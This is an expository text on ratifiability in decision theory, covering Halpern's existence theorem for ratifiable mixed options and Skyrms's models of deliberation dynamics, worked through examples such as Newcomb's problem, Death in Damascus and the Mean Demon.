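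The proof relies on a property of averages. Suppose several pieces of information would each lead her to choose A. A has the highest causal expected utility given each of them, so it also has the highest when she knows only that one of them is true. Learning that one of them is true is the same as learning that she chooses A, so A is ratifiable.

In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable, so an agent with this much self-knowledge gives zero credence to one-boxing. P(K | one box) is then undefined, so she can no longer use the definition to show that one-boxing is not ratifiable.

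The simplest remedy is to take the agent's credences conditional on each option as inputs, as Halpern prefers. The agent can then test both options for ratifiability even if she is certain which one she will choose.

These inputs need to fit with her other credences. If her credence in the million is 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing, her present credence in it should be between the two. A present credence of 0.95 would not fit with any credences about her own choice. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, suggests a suitable requirement, which allows gaps in an agent's credences as long as there is some way to fill them that obeys the laws of probability.

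Shin (1991), in *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs*, formalises Jeffrey's idea and then obtains the same structure more directly from a theory of counterfactual beliefs, or beliefs about what would be true if things were different. People often have such beliefs about things they are certain they will not do, as when someone who would never jump off a bridge is confident about what would happen if she did.

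Whether an option is ratifiable depends on which counterfactual the agent considers. If she asks what would be in the opaque box if she took only that box, a causal decision theorist will answer that the contents would be the same as they are now. With weights based on that answer, U(B | A) equals U(B), so an option is ratifiable whenever it maximises U by her present credences. To get Jeffrey's condition, she has to ask what she would believe about the contents if she learned that she was taking only that box.

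Shin also concludes that Bayesian decision theory, which for Jeffrey meant maximising V, coincides with causal decision theory under suitable formalisations and certain restrictions on beliefs. A result by Skyrms shows why some restrictions are necessary. In the earlier example, the predictor puts either $10 in the left box or $20 in the right one, depending on which box it expects the agent to open. If the predictor is certain to be right, V is 10 for the left box and 20 for the right. But once the agent is sure that she will open the left box, U is 10 for the left and 0 for the right.

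Skyrms used a case of this form to show that V and U do not always come to agree as an agent makes up her mind. He assumed that her credences in the states given each option change continuously, and that she never exposes herself to a set of bets that is certain to lose money. He accepted that someone could avoid the result by arguing that some kinds of rational agent should not start with such credences.

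Another proposal has the agent try every option with some small probability, as many learning programs do, so that she never divides by zero. But the resulting credences may describe an accidental choice instead of a deliberate one. Suppose the man in Damascus intends to stay, but a random device sends him to Aleppo 1% of the time. Death predicts the man's intentions with 90% accuracy but cannot foresee what the device will do. If the man goes to Aleppo, the device sent him, so the book still lists Damascus with probability 0.9. By Skyrms's formula, going to Aleppo is then worth −1 and staying −9, which makes Aleppo ratifiable. Yet if he decided to go to Aleppo, he would expect Death to be waiting there.

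### Credences about one's own choice

Some philosophers deny that an agent can have credences about a choice while she is making it, so they would reject P(A) even when it is not zero. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, held that a decision theory should contain no such credences. He interprets a remark like "I'm unlikely to wear shorts outdoors this winter" as a prediction about circumstances. The speaker doubts that the weather will be warm enough, or that someone will offer him 1,000 marks to do it.

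One of Spohn's arguments is that these credences make no difference to what the agent does. She chooses the option she likes best, no matter how probable it is, so neither her choices nor her preferences reveal these credences.

He also argues that she cannot express them in bets. A person who thinks an event 70% likely should be willing to pay up to $7 for a bet that pays $10 if it happens, and up to $70 for one that pays $100. But whether an agent accepts a bet on her own action depends on the size of the gain, so no odds represent her credence. Suppose she prefers B to A by 4 units. If a bet on A costs 10 and pays 15, she can gain 5 by taking the bet and doing A, which outweighs her preference for B. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, the odds are the same but the gain is only 2, so she refuses. Rabinowicz, who constructed this example to clarify the argument, objects that it assumes she is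 certain to do A if she takes the bet.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends a similar view with a different argument. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, and someone offers her a bet that pays 10 units if she chooses A. She can take the bet and then choose A, so she gains at any price below 10 and breaks even at 10. If the highest price she would pay reflects her credence, she must be certain that she will choose A. But Levi also holds that something is an option for her only if she regards it as a serious possibility, so B is no longer an option. A theory of rational choice would then have nothing to rule out, because all her options would be rational.

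Levi claims that an agent's credences about her present choice are useless for deliberation unless she can calculate expected values with them, and that using them in this way makes the principles of rational choice empty. He does not claim that having such credences is incoherent, and he has no objection to credences about choices she will make later.

Rabinowicz replies that being willing to take the bet and choose A does not mean being willing to take the bet by itself. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but he will not want to accelerate if he might fail to change lanes. Similarly, an agent who is unsure whether she will choose A should not pay 10 for a bet that pays at most 10. Levi answers that this doubt does not arise in his example, because she controls both the bet and the choice. If she doesn't control the choice, she is predicting what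 she will do rather than deliberating about it.

A bet she can win at will is a poor way to measure what she expects to do, so even if Levi is right that she would pay 10, this doesn't show that she is certain, or that she has no credence at all. Rabinowicz also points out that she may have had good evidence yesterday about what she would choose today. If she still remembers that evidence, it is unclear why she should lose the credence when she starts to deliberate. He suggests on behalf of his opponents that she might keep the credence as a believer but set it aside as a decision-maker.

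Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* rejects the main arguments against such credences and proposes many uses for them. Liu and Price's *Deliberation and Prediction* (2018) argues that much of the disagreement is about terminology or depends on which model of an agent one has in mind.

If Levi and Spohn are right, Jeffrey's definition fails as it stands, because it needs the probability of each combination of decision and act. Skyrms's definition also fails if P(K | A) is defined as a ratio with P(A) as the denominator, but his inequality still works if the credences conditional on each option are separate inputs, as Halpern prefers. Spohn favours a general model of this kind by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, which has a separate probability distribution for each option. Rabinowicz agrees that an agent could have credences conditional on her options without having credences in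 the options themselves.

Ordinary causal expected utility does less well, because it uses the agent's present credences in the states. Spohn notes that when a state is more likely given one option than another, these present credences determine her credences about her own choice. In Newcomb's problem, suppose her credence that the million is there is 0.9 given one-boxing, 0.1 given two-boxing and 0.3 overall. Then:

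P(one box) = (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25

If she can't have a credence of 0.25 in one-boxing, she can't have a credence of 0.3 in the million either. She can still see that two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever the box contains. The man in Damascus can't make such a comparison, so U has no value for either city. He can still work out that neither city is ratifiable, because that requires only his credences given each choice. Levi draws the stronger conclusion that situations like Newcomb's problem are not proper decision problems and so cannot bring causal decision theory into conflict with its rivals.

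If an agent has no credences about her own choice, Harper's rule also gives her no way to choose between several ratifiable options, because it compares them by her present credences. The problem is greatest for theories on which deliberation ends in a deliberative equilibrium, a distribution of credences over her own options that further thought gives her no reason to change. She cannot be in such an equilibrium without those credences.

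## When a ratifiable choice is guaranteed to exist

A problem can have several ratifiable pure options, only one, or none. Both boxes are ratifiable when a predictor puts money in the box it expects the agent to open. Only two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, and neither city is ratifiable in Death in Damascus. Skyrms wrote in 1990 that the existence of ratifiable options "calls for careful examination", but did not prove a theorem about it. Halpern proved one in 2018 for agents who can randomise.

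### The Mean Demon

Skyrms gives an example in which a demon has predicted which of two options an agent will choose and has arranged to hurt her if she chooses as predicted. The demon is never wrong, and the agent cannot randomise. Her payoffs are:

| | Demon predicted option 1 | Demon predicted option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose option 1 | −50 | 0 |
| Choose option 2 | 0 | −100 |

If she supposes that she chooses option 1, she is certain that the demon predicted it, so option 1 is worth −50 and option 2 is worth 0. If she supposes that she chooses option 2, option 2 is worth −100 and option 1 is worth 0, so neither option is ratifiable.

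This conflicts with some seemingly modest assumptions about self-knowledge. Skyrms proves that an agent with enough self-knowledge is certain to choose a ratifiable option, a result he calls the ratifiability lemma. The proof requires her to know that she will maximise causal expected utility and how she will break ties.

An agent can have this self-knowledge only if she has a ratifiable option, so the lemma does not prove that ratifiable options exist. She has none against the Mean Demon. If she knew that she would choose option 1, she would be certain that the demon had predicted it. Option 2 would then be better, and an agent who maximises would choose it instead. For the same reason, she cannot know that she will choose option 2.

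Skyrms then drops the assumption that she knows how she will break ties. Let x be her credence, when she has finished thinking, that she will choose option 1. Since the demon is never wrong, x is also her credence that the demon predicted option 1, so:

- U(option 1) = −50x
- U(option 2) = −100(1 − x)

She knows that she will choose the better option. If x were above 2/3, option 2 would be better, so she would be certain of choosing it and x would be 0. If x were below 2/3, option 1 would be better, so x would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so x must be exactly 2/3, where each option is worth about −33.3.

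Her credences before she starts thinking must also be 2/3 and 1/3, because her present credence in a choice should equal the average of the credences she might end up with. Both options have the highest expected utility, so knowing that she will maximise tells her only that she will choose one of them.

Skyrms contrasts this with an agent who will maximise but does not know it, and who can therefore have any credences about her choice. The restriction to 2/3 and 1/3 comes from an agent's knowledge of her own rationality, and it does not make either option ratifiable. If she supposes that she chooses option 1, she still finds that option 2 would be better.

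### Halpern's conditions

Skyrms notes that the agent would have a ratifiable option if she could randomise freely, provided that her mixed options were not correlated with the states. Halpern found that such conditions take some care to state precisely, and that free randomising is not enough by itself.

His theorem covers problems with finitely many pure options, A₁ to Aₙ, and finitely many states. A mixed option x selects each Aᵢ with probability xᵢ, and these probabilities add up to 1. A pure option is the special case in which one of the probabilities is 1. The agent can choose any mixed option.

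Halpern's condition 3 is about cost. In every state K, the payoff of a mixed option must be the average of the payoffs of its parts:

u(x, K) = Σ xᵢ × u(Aᵢ, K)

If two options each pay $1,000 in some state, a coin toss between them must also be worth $1,000 in that state. A rule that gives nothing to anyone who tosses a coin would violate this condition.

Condition 4 is about evidence. The agent's credence in a state given a mixed option must be the average of her credences given its parts:

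P(K | x) = Σ xᵢ × P(K | Aᵢ)

Harper had relied on the same assumption in 1986 and warned that it might sometimes fail.

If both conditions hold, at least one mixed option is ratifiable. Supposing the agent chooses it, no other option, pure or mixed, has a higher causal expected utility.

Against the Mean Demon, a mix that gives option 1 probability 2/3 is ratifiable. Under the evidence condition, an agent who chooses this mix has a credence of 2/3 that the demon predicted option 1. Both options and the mix are then worth about −33.3. Skyrms derived the same numbers as credences, but here 2/3 is the probability built into a device that the agent can choose to use.

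The evidence condition differs from a requirement that randomising be no evidence about the state. Suppose the agent's credence that the demon predicted option 1 is 1/2 whenever she randomises, whatever probabilities she uses. Option 1 is then worth −25 and option 2 −50, so she prefers choosing option 1 outright to any mix. But if she chooses option 1 outright, she prefers option 2. No option is ratifiable, even though randomising carries no penalty and its probabilities have no connection to the prediction.

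### The red box and the blue box

Halpern illustrates the theorem with a variant of Newcomb's problem. An agent may open one of two boxes, red or blue. An extremely accurate predictor has put $1,000 in the box it expected her not to open. Neither box is ratifiable, because whichever one she settles on, she expects the money to be in the other.

Now give her a device that she can set to any number α between 0 and 1. The device opens the red box with probability α and otherwise opens the blue one. Say that the predictor is right 99% of the time. Her credence that the money is in the red box is then 0.01 if she chooses red and 0.99 if she chooses blue. By the evidence condition, her credence if she sets the device to α is:

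P(money in red | α) = 0.01α + 0.99(1 − α) = 0.99 − 0.98α

On the supposition that she uses this setting, the two boxes are worth:

- red: 1,000 × (0.99 − 0.98α)
- blue: 1,000 × (0.01 + 0.98α)

At α = 0.6, the red box is worth $402 and the blue one $598. The device gives her a 60% chance of the red box and a 40% chance of the blue one, so using it is worth about $480. She would do better to open the blue box directly. The same is true of every setting above 1/2, and below 1/2 she would do better to open the red box. At α = 1/2, each box is worth $500 and so is the device, which makes using the device at this setting the only ratifiable option.

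A ratifiable mix always makes the options it combines equally good. If one were better than another, the agent would prefer to choose the better one outright.

### The proof

Halpern's proof treats a ratifiable option as a fixed point. Let X be the set of all mixed options. For each x in X, let f(x) be the set of best responses to x, which are the options with the highest causal expected utility supposing that the agent chooses x. An option x is ratifiable exactly when it is a best response to itself, which means that x belongs to f(x).

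With only two boxes, we can draw this as a graph in a square, with the setting α along the bottom and the best responses up the side. For settings below 1/2, the best response is to open the red box, which is the setting 1, so the graph runs along the top edge. For settings above 1/2, the best response is to open the blue box, so the graph runs along the bottom edge. At 1/2 every setting is a best response, so the graph also includes a vertical line from top to bottom.

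Ratifiable options are the points where the graph meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph runs from the top left corner to the bottom right without a gap, so it must cross the diagonal, and it does so at 1/2.

When there are more options, Halpern uses a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1941. John Nash used it to show that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players can randomise. By Kakutani's theorem, some x belongs to f(x) if four requirements hold:

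1. X is non-empty, convex and compact.
2. f(x) is never empty.
3. f(x) is always convex.
4. f has a closed graph.

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A set of points in ordinary space is compact if it is bounded, meaning it doesn't stretch to infinity, and includes its boundary. With three pure options, X is a triangle with the pure options at its corners, and with four it is a solid with four corners. X is convex because any mixture of two mixed options is itself a mixed option. X is bounded because no probability can be less than 0 or more than 1, and it includes its boundary, where some of the probabilities are 0, so it is compact.

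The other requirements depend on how the expected utilities behave. Putting the cost and evidence conditions together gives the value of any option y on the supposition that the agent chooses x:

U(y | x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ × yⱼ × U(Aⱼ | Aᵢ)

The right-hand side depends only on the probabilities and the values of the pure options on the supposition of each pure option. Small changes in x or y therefore cause only small changes in U(y | x).

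For a given x, the value of a mix is an average of the values of its parts, so no mix has a higher value than the best pure option. There are finitely many pure options, so one of them is best and f(x) is not empty. If two options are tied for best, any mix of them has the same value and is also best, so f(x) is convex.

A graph is closed if it includes every point it gets arbitrarily close to. Suppose the options x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on converge to x, and that y₁ is a best response to x₁, y₂ to x₂, and so on, with these responses converging to y. The graph is closed if y must then be a best response to x. If y were not a best response, some option z would be better than y by a definite margin on the supposition of x. Since expected utilities change continuously, z would also be better than yₙ on the supposition of xₙ for all large enough n, so yₙ would not be a best response to xₙ.

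All four requirements hold, so Kakutani's theorem guarantees a ratifiable option. The double sum is also the average payoff of a player who uses y against an opponent who uses x. So Halpern's theorem amounts to saying that any game in which two players have the same options and face the same table of payoffs has an equilibrium in which both use the same mix.

### When randomising has a cost

Suppose using the device on the red and blue boxes costs $10. At a setting of 1/2, opening either box directly is worth $500, but using the device is worth only $490. Every other setting was already worse than opening one of the boxes, so no option is ratifiable.

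In the drawing, only the two ends of the vertical line at 1/2 remain, because opening either box directly is still a best response but using the device is not. The diagonal passes through the gap between them. In terms of the proof, f(1/2) is no longer convex.

A fee of one cent would have the same effect, because a ratifiable mix is no better than the options it combines. Halpern credits Reed Richter with showing in 1984 that ratifiable options may not exist when randomising carries a penalty. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) found the same problem in rock-paper-scissors with such a penalty. Their players choose computer programs and lose utility for using more complex ones.

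They also show that the game has no equilibrium even when coin tosses are free, if a program must pay for any computation beyond its first 10,000 steps. A program that tosses a fair coin at most T times makes each move with a probability of the form m/2^T, where m is a whole number, so it can never make a move with probability exactly 1/3.

The Mean Demon is a problem for the same reason, since its only ratifiable mix needs a probability of exactly 2/3. If the agent may toss a fair coin only twice, the closest she can get is 3/4. On the supposition that she uses that mix, the mix is worth about −34.4 and choosing option 2 outright is worth −25. With ten tosses she can get to 683/1,024, and the difference in value shrinks to about 0.03. She still has no ratifiable option, but this mix is very nearly ratifiable.

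Costs do not always prevent an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass prove that, under some technical conditions, their games have one if the cost of a mix is the average of the costs of its parts. For example, suppose opening the red box costs $5 and opening the blue one is free. If the agent pays only for the box that is opened, the randomising device has a ratifiable setting just below 1/2. An extra charge for randomising itself can prevent an equilibrium.

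Halpern and Pass cite rock-paper-scissors tournaments as a sign that randomising takes mental effort, because the champions clearly do not choose among the three moves with equal probability. This is weak evidence, since a player who expects to outguess her opponents has a reason not to randomise even if it takes no effort.

In 2014 Arif Ahmed argued against causal decision theory using a case in which the man in Damascus can pay a small fee to let a coin choose his city. Death cannot predict how the coin will land, so paying lowers the man's chance of dying from almost 1 to 1/2, which seems clearly worthwhile. Yet if he expects to toss the coin, he thinks going straight to either city would give him the same chance without the fee.

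The blog post *Dicing with death* defends this reasoning by making the coin toss worse for the man, who would now lose both his arms if he tossed it. If he is confident that he will toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks clearly better, because he would have the same chance of survival and keep his arms. This makes it less obvious that he should toss the coin, but it does not show what he should do instead. The post concedes that it is awkward if causal decision theory permits none of his options.

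Halpern's cost condition also fails, even without a fee, if the predictor can foresee the device's result. Suppose Death predicts a fair coin toss with 90% accuracy. The toss is then worth −9 to the man, because Death will probably be wherever the coin sends him. But he doesn't know which city that is, so going straight to either one is worth −5. Harper avoids the problem by assuming Death can predict which mix a person chooses but not its result. Schwarz raises a similar difficulty about predictors who can foresee what an undecided person will end up doing.

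### When randomising is special evidence

To show that free randomising is not enough, Halpern changes the predictor in the box example. The new predictor treats people who open a box directly as before, but if it expects someone to randomise, it puts the money in the red box. Suppose it is also right about this 99% of the time. Supposing that the agent uses the device at any setting strictly between 0 and 1, the red box is worth $990 and the blue one $10, so she would rather open the red box directly. But if she decides to do that, she expects the money to be in the blue box, so no option is ratifiable.

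The device is still free, so the cost condition holds. The evidence condition does not hold, because a fair toss should leave her 50% confident that the money is in the red box, and here it leaves her 99% confident. The proof then fails because the graph is not closed. For settings of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, the best response is always to open the red box. These settings approach opening the red box directly, but the best response to that is to open the blue one.

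This predictor favours people who randomise. An agent who sets the device to 0.999 can expect about $989, nearly twice as much as from the ratifiable setting in the original problem. Supposing she chooses that setting, she would expect only about $1 more from opening the red box directly. Her expected payoff keeps rising as she raises the setting towards 1, but at 1 she is no longer randomising and the money is probably in the other box.

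Halpern acknowledges that the evidence condition is a substantial assumption. He supports it by noting that if the device has a 60% chance of opening the red box, there is a 60% chance that the agent's credences given red will apply. But this reasoning seems to fit a predictor who foresees which box the device will open, and with such a predictor the cost condition fails.

The two conditions can both hold if the predictor simulates the agent and uses a separate device whenever the simulated agent would randomise. If the agent has a 60% chance of opening the red box, so does the simulated agent, but the two results are independent. Harper treats Richter's example in this way by assuming that your partner will copy your mix but not its result.

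A predictor can violate the evidence condition without treating randomising as special. Suppose Death always knows the setting of the man's device but cannot foresee its result. Death goes to Aleppo if the probability that the man goes there is at least 1/2, and otherwise to Damascus. Let q be the probability that the man goes to Aleppo:

- If q is at least 1/2, Death will be in Aleppo. The mix is worth −10q, which is −5 at best, and staying in Damascus is worth 0.
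- If q is below 1/2, Death will be in Damascus. The mix is worth −10(1 − q), which is less than −5, and going to Aleppo is worth 0.

For every value of q, including the pure options where q is 0 or 1, the man would do better by choosing one of the cities outright, so no option is ratifiable.

Randomising carries no penalty here, and there is always exactly one best response, so f(x) is never empty and always convex. But the graph is not closed. For q = 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, the best response is to go to Aleppo. These values approach 1/2, but at q = 1/2 the best response is to stay in Damascus. The jump is possible because the evidence condition fails. If the man tosses a fair coin, he is certain that Death will be in Aleppo, when the condition requires him to be 50% confident.

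Smaller steps helped the agent who had only a fair coin, but they do not help the man, because every mix is worse than one of the cities by at least 5 units, half the difference between living and dying.

Harper assumes something very similar when discussing Death in Damascus, where Death goes to whichever city the man is more likely to be in. He recommends an even mix because it gives the same average payoff wherever Death goes. A fair toss does the same against the threshold predictor, since it is worth −5 in either case. But if Death always goes to Aleppo when the man is equally likely to be in either city, the man can do better than −5 by staying in Damascus. The fair toss is ratifiable only if Death is also equally likely to go to either city when the man's chances are exactly 1/2, for instance because Death tosses a separate coin to break the tie.

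Whether Halpern's theorem applies can depend on details of the predictor that most examples leave out. For instance, the evidence condition holds if the predictor runs a simulation with its own coin, but not if it works out the agent's most likely choice and acts on that.

### Infinitely many options

The theorem assumes finitely many states, but the proof uses them only to calculate the value of each pure option on the supposition that any given one is chosen. If there are finitely many options and all these values are finite, the number of states makes no difference.

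Having infinitely many pure options can matter more. Halpern and Pass note that a game with infinitely many actions may not be compact, and the same is true of decision problems. Suppose an agent names a whole number and wins $1 if that number is higher than the one a predictor expected. The predictor is never wrong about pure options and simulates mixed ones with a separate device, so both of Halpern's conditions hold.

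No option is ratifiable, whether pure or mixed. If she settles on 7, she expects the predictor to have predicted 7, so 8 would win. If she randomises, her number and the predictor's are independent draws from the same distribution, so hers is higher at most half the time and the mix is worth at most $0.50. But she could get an expected $0.99 by naming a number so large that the predictor's is 99% likely to be lower.

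The proof fails here partly because some options have no best response. If a mix gives every whole number some probability, naming a higher number always improves her chances a little, so f(x) is empty. The set of options is also not compact, because the numbers go on forever without approaching any option she could choose.

With an upper limit of 10, the problem has a ratifiable choice, which is to name 10. If the agent settles on 10, she expects the predictor to have predicted 10, so no number she could name would win. All her options are then worth nothing, so she has no reason to switch.

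Some problems with infinitely many pure options have a ratifiable mix even though no pure option is ratifiable. In the early 1950s, Irving Glicksberg and Ky Fan extended Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces. With their version, the proof still works for options on a line segment that includes its ends, as long as the value of one option, supposing another is chosen, varies continuously with the two options.

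For example, suppose the agent turns a dial to any position from 0 to 1, and her payoff is the distance between her position and the one the predictor expected. She can't ratify any single position, because she would do better at one of the ends. But she can ratify an even mix of 0 and 1, because the predictor is then equally likely to have expected either end, so every position has an expected payoff of 1/2. If the dial can get arbitrarily close to 0 and 1 but never reach them, she has no ratifiable option, pure or mixed.

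## Deliberation as a process that can reach an equilibrium

An agent who faces the Mean Demon, which hurts her if she chooses as it predicted, has no ratifiable option unless she can randomise. As she deliberates, her expectations about her own choice change. Skyrms modelled this process as a series of steps in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). If the process stops, she is in a deliberative equilibrium, a state that further thought gives her no reason to change. Under fairly mild assumptions, such an equilibrium exists even when no option is ratifiable, but deliberation does not always reach it.

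### The Nash map

The agent starts in a state of indecision, with some credence in each of her options. She calculates the causal expected utility of every option from her current credences in the states, then shifts credence towards the options that look better than her present state of indecision. Since her choice is evidence about the states, her credences in the states change too. She then repeats the process with her new credences.

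To carry this out, she needs a value for her present position. Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, explains that Skyrms used the average of her options' utilities, weighted by her credences in choosing them. He called this the value of the status quo:

U(SQ) = Σ p(A) × U(A)

Here p(A) is her credence that she will choose A. The gain of A is U(A) − U(SQ) if A is better than the status quo, and zero otherwise. One of the rules Skyrms studied adapts a construction that Nash used to prove that finite games have equilibria. It replaces each p(A) with:

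new p(A) = (k × p(A) + gain(A)) / (k + sum of all gains)

The new credences add up to 1, because the numerators add up to the denominator. The constant k is positive, and a higher k means smaller steps. Readers can try the rule on a web page by wo (2008), *Deliberation Dynamics*, which computes the steps for any starting credences.

Suppose an agent facing the Mean Demon starts with a credence of 1/2 in each option. If the penalty for choosing as predicted is 50 for option 1 and 100 for option 2, option 1 is worth −25, option 2 is worth −50, and the status quo is worth −37.5. Only option 1 improves on the status quo, with a gain of 12.5. With k = 50, her new credence in option 1 is (50 × 0.5 + 12.5) / (50 + 12.5) = 0.6.

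The Nash map is one of many rules that "seek the good", in Skyrms's phrase. As Harper states the requirement, such a rule raises an option's credence only if that option is better than the status quo, and it raises the total credence of all the better options. Deliberation can follow different paths under different rules of this kind, but the rules have the same equilibria.

Another rule Skyrms studied, the Darwin rule, comes from evolutionary game theory. It multiplies p(A) by U(A)/U(SQ), with utilities shifted so that the worst outcome is zero. For the Mean Demon, this means adding 100 to every payoff. If her credence in option 1 starts at 1/2, it rises to 0.60, 0.64 and 0.65, approaching 2/3. But multiplying zero by anything gives zero, so the Darwin rule can never raise her credence in an option from zero. If she starts certain of option 1, she stays certain, even though option 2 would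 be better by 50. The Nash map avoids this defect because an option with zero credence can still have a gain.

### Why an equilibrium exists

The existence proof needs three assumptions:

1. The agent has finitely many options.
2. The utility of each option changes continuously with her credences over her options.
3. Her credence in each state is the average of her credences in it given each option, weighted by her credences in the options.

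The third assumption follows from the laws of probability at any one moment, but it also requires her credences given each option to stay fixed while she deliberates. For example, the man in Damascus is always 90% confident that the book lists Damascus if he stays and 10% confident that it does if he leaves, however far he leans towards either city. With finite payoffs, this averaging also makes the utilities continuous, so the second assumption follows from the third.

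With n options, each state of indecision is a list of n credences that add up to 1. The set of all such lists is convex and compact, like the set of mixed options in Halpern's proof. The Nash map takes each list to a list in the same set, and it is continuous because the gains change continuously and the denominator is never less than k. L. E. J. Brouwer proved in the early twentieth century that any continuous function from a set like this to itself has a fixed point. So the Nash map leaves at least one state of indecision p unchanged.

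With two options, an equilibrium exists for the same reason as in the drawing for the red and blue boxes. A graph of her new credence in option 1 against her old one has no gaps, so it must meet the diagonal, where the two credences are equal.

It remains to show that a fixed point is an equilibrium, in the sense that no option looks better than the status quo. Let G be the sum of the gains. If p is unchanged, then for every option A:

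p(A) × (k + G) = k × p(A) + gain(A)

Subtracting k × p(A) from both sides leaves p(A) × G = gain(A). An average cannot be lower than all the numbers it averages, so at least one option with positive credence is no better than the status quo. That option has zero gain, so its credence times G is zero. Since its credence is positive, G must be zero, and so every gain is zero.

So all the options she might choose are equally good. If one were worse than the average, another would have to be better than the average and would have a gain that was not zero. Against the Mean Demon, the options are equally good only at the credence of 2/3 that Skyrms derived from the agent's self-knowledge. The argument does not depend on the constant k, so changing k never moves an equilibrium.

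The proof requires no randomising device, so it doesn't need Halpern's condition that randomising is free. The agent choosing between the red and blue boxes had no ratifiable option when using the device cost $10, but she still had a deliberative equilibrium. If she is equally confident of opening either box, each is worth $500, and she has no reason to favour either one.

The assumptions rule out some decision problems. The agent who wins by naming a higher number than a predictor expected has no equilibrium, because some larger number always looks better than her status quo. Continuity can also fail, as it did when Death responded to the setting of the man's device. If the man knows that Death will be in Aleppo if and only if his own final credence in going there is at least 1/2, he has no equilibrium, even with only two options.

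Fixed credences given each option are sufficient for the proof but not necessary. Skyrms supposed that each player in a game repeats the other's calculations and uses the results as her estimate of what the other will do. Harper shows that this can be incompatible with fixed conditional credences. In one of his examples, the first player's credence that she will defy a threat rises from 0.545 to 0.624 in one step, while her credence that her opponent will back down rises from 0.692 to 0.782. If her conditional credences had stayed fixed, her credence that the opponent will back down given that she defies would have to be about 1.2, which is impossible. Brouwer's theorem still applies to the two players' credences taken together as long as they change continuously. Under Skyrms's assumptions about what the players know of each other, the equilibria they can reach in this way are exactly the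 Nash equilibria of the game.

### Why deliberation may not arrive

A fixed-point theorem guarantees that a resting place exists without showing that any path leads there. The Mean Demon illustrates the difference well, because everything about the problem stays the same except the size of the agent's steps. Her credence in option 1 starts at 1/2 and develops as follows:

| Step | k = 50 | k = 20 | k = 1 |
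|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

With k = 50, her credence approaches 2/3 from below. With k = 20, it overshoots at first and then settles. With k = 1, it eventually alternates forever between about 0.99 and 0.02, which average about 0.5 rather than 2/3.

She overshoots because she treats her current utilities as if they would still hold after a large shift in credence. Suppose her credence is a small distance e below the equilibrium of 2/3. The next step raises it by about 16.7e/k. If it is e above 2/3, the next step lowers it by about 66.7e/k. When k is below about 13.3, two successive steps leave her further from 2/3, even if she starts very close to it. wo advises users to increase k if the process does not reach an equilibrium.

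No value of k is natural, because its effect depends on the unit of utility. Measuring the Mean Demon's payoffs in units one fiftieth the size would multiply every gain by 50, which has the same effect as lowering k from 50 to 1. Whether the agent settles would then depend on her choice of unit, unless she adjusts k to match.

In continuous time, the agent's credences change smoothly instead of in steps. When there are two options and one equilibrium between them, as in Death in Damascus, her credence that she will choose a given option rises if it is below the equilibrium and falls if it is above, and it cannot jump across. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that continuous rules that seek the good are certain to converge in that problem. If she deliberates in separate steps, her credence can oscillate, but convergence can still be certain if the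 steps shrink suitably as she deliberates.

Armendt adds that stable equilibria are not always available when there are more than two options. Suppose three boxes stand in a circle, and a predictor who is never wrong has predicted which one the agent will open. The predicted box is worth 0 to her, the next one clockwise is worth 1, and the third is worth −2. Her only equilibrium is a credence of 1/3 in opening each box. If she leans towards one box, the next one clockwise looks better, and once she leans towards that one, the next looks better again. Under the continuous version of the Nash map, the sum of her squared gains, which is zero only in equilibrium, grows whenever her credences are close to 1/3 but not exactly 1/3. So even continuous deliberation moves her away from equilibrium. If the third box were worth −0.5 instead of −2, the same process would settle at 1/3.

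Harper writes that a rule which seeks the good "will lead to" an equilibrium when the agent's credences respond continuously to her deliberation. An equilibrium does exist under these conditions, but an agent who deliberates by the Nash map with k = 1 will not always reach one.

Halpern's argument that ratifiable options exist also depends on a fixed-point theorem, so it cannot establish convergence either. Suppose the agent choosing between the red and blue boxes sets her device to 0.6 and then keeps replacing her setting with a best response to it. The best response to 0.6 is to open the blue box, the best response to opening the blue box is to open the red one, and the best response to opening the red box is to open the blue one, so she alternates between them and never reaches the ratifiable setting of 1/2. Showing convergence would require a further argument about a particular process.

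Deliberation can also arrive at an equilibrium that seems to be the wrong one. Harper describes a game in which the first player can opt out, go left or go right. If she does not opt out, the second player goes left or right without knowing which way she went. Their payoffs, with the first player's given first, are:

| | Second player goes left | Second player goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Opt out | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
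| Go left | 3, 1 | −2, 0 |
| Go right | 2, 0 | −1, 1 |

Suppose both players start out treating all options as equally likely. Opting out is worth 1 to the first player, while going left and going right are each worth 0.5, so she shifts towards opting out. Her credences in left and right stay equal, so the second player has no reason to favour either direction. Deliberation ends with the first player opting out.

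Harper argues that rational players would both go left. Going right makes no sense for the first player, because the second player's best reply would leave her with −1. So if she does not opt out, the second player should expect her to have gone left, and should go left too. Even if she opts out, she should still think that going left would have given her 3, so opting out is not ratifiable. Her deliberation reached the equilibrium it did only because of the credences it started from. A theory that uses the Nash or Darwin rule must therefore also restrict players' starting credences to get the better answer.

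### Whether the agent has to reach equilibrium

Frank Arntzenius, James Joyce and Brad Armendt all apply Skyrms's process to unstable decisions, but they need different things from it. Joyce's main example is Murder Lesion, which Andy Egan proposed in 2007 as an objection to causal decision theory. In the version in Joyce's *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (2011), the agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10, not shooting is worth 0, and missing is worth −30 because he would take revenge. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerve but makes the hands tremble. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and all of them miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and all of them hit.

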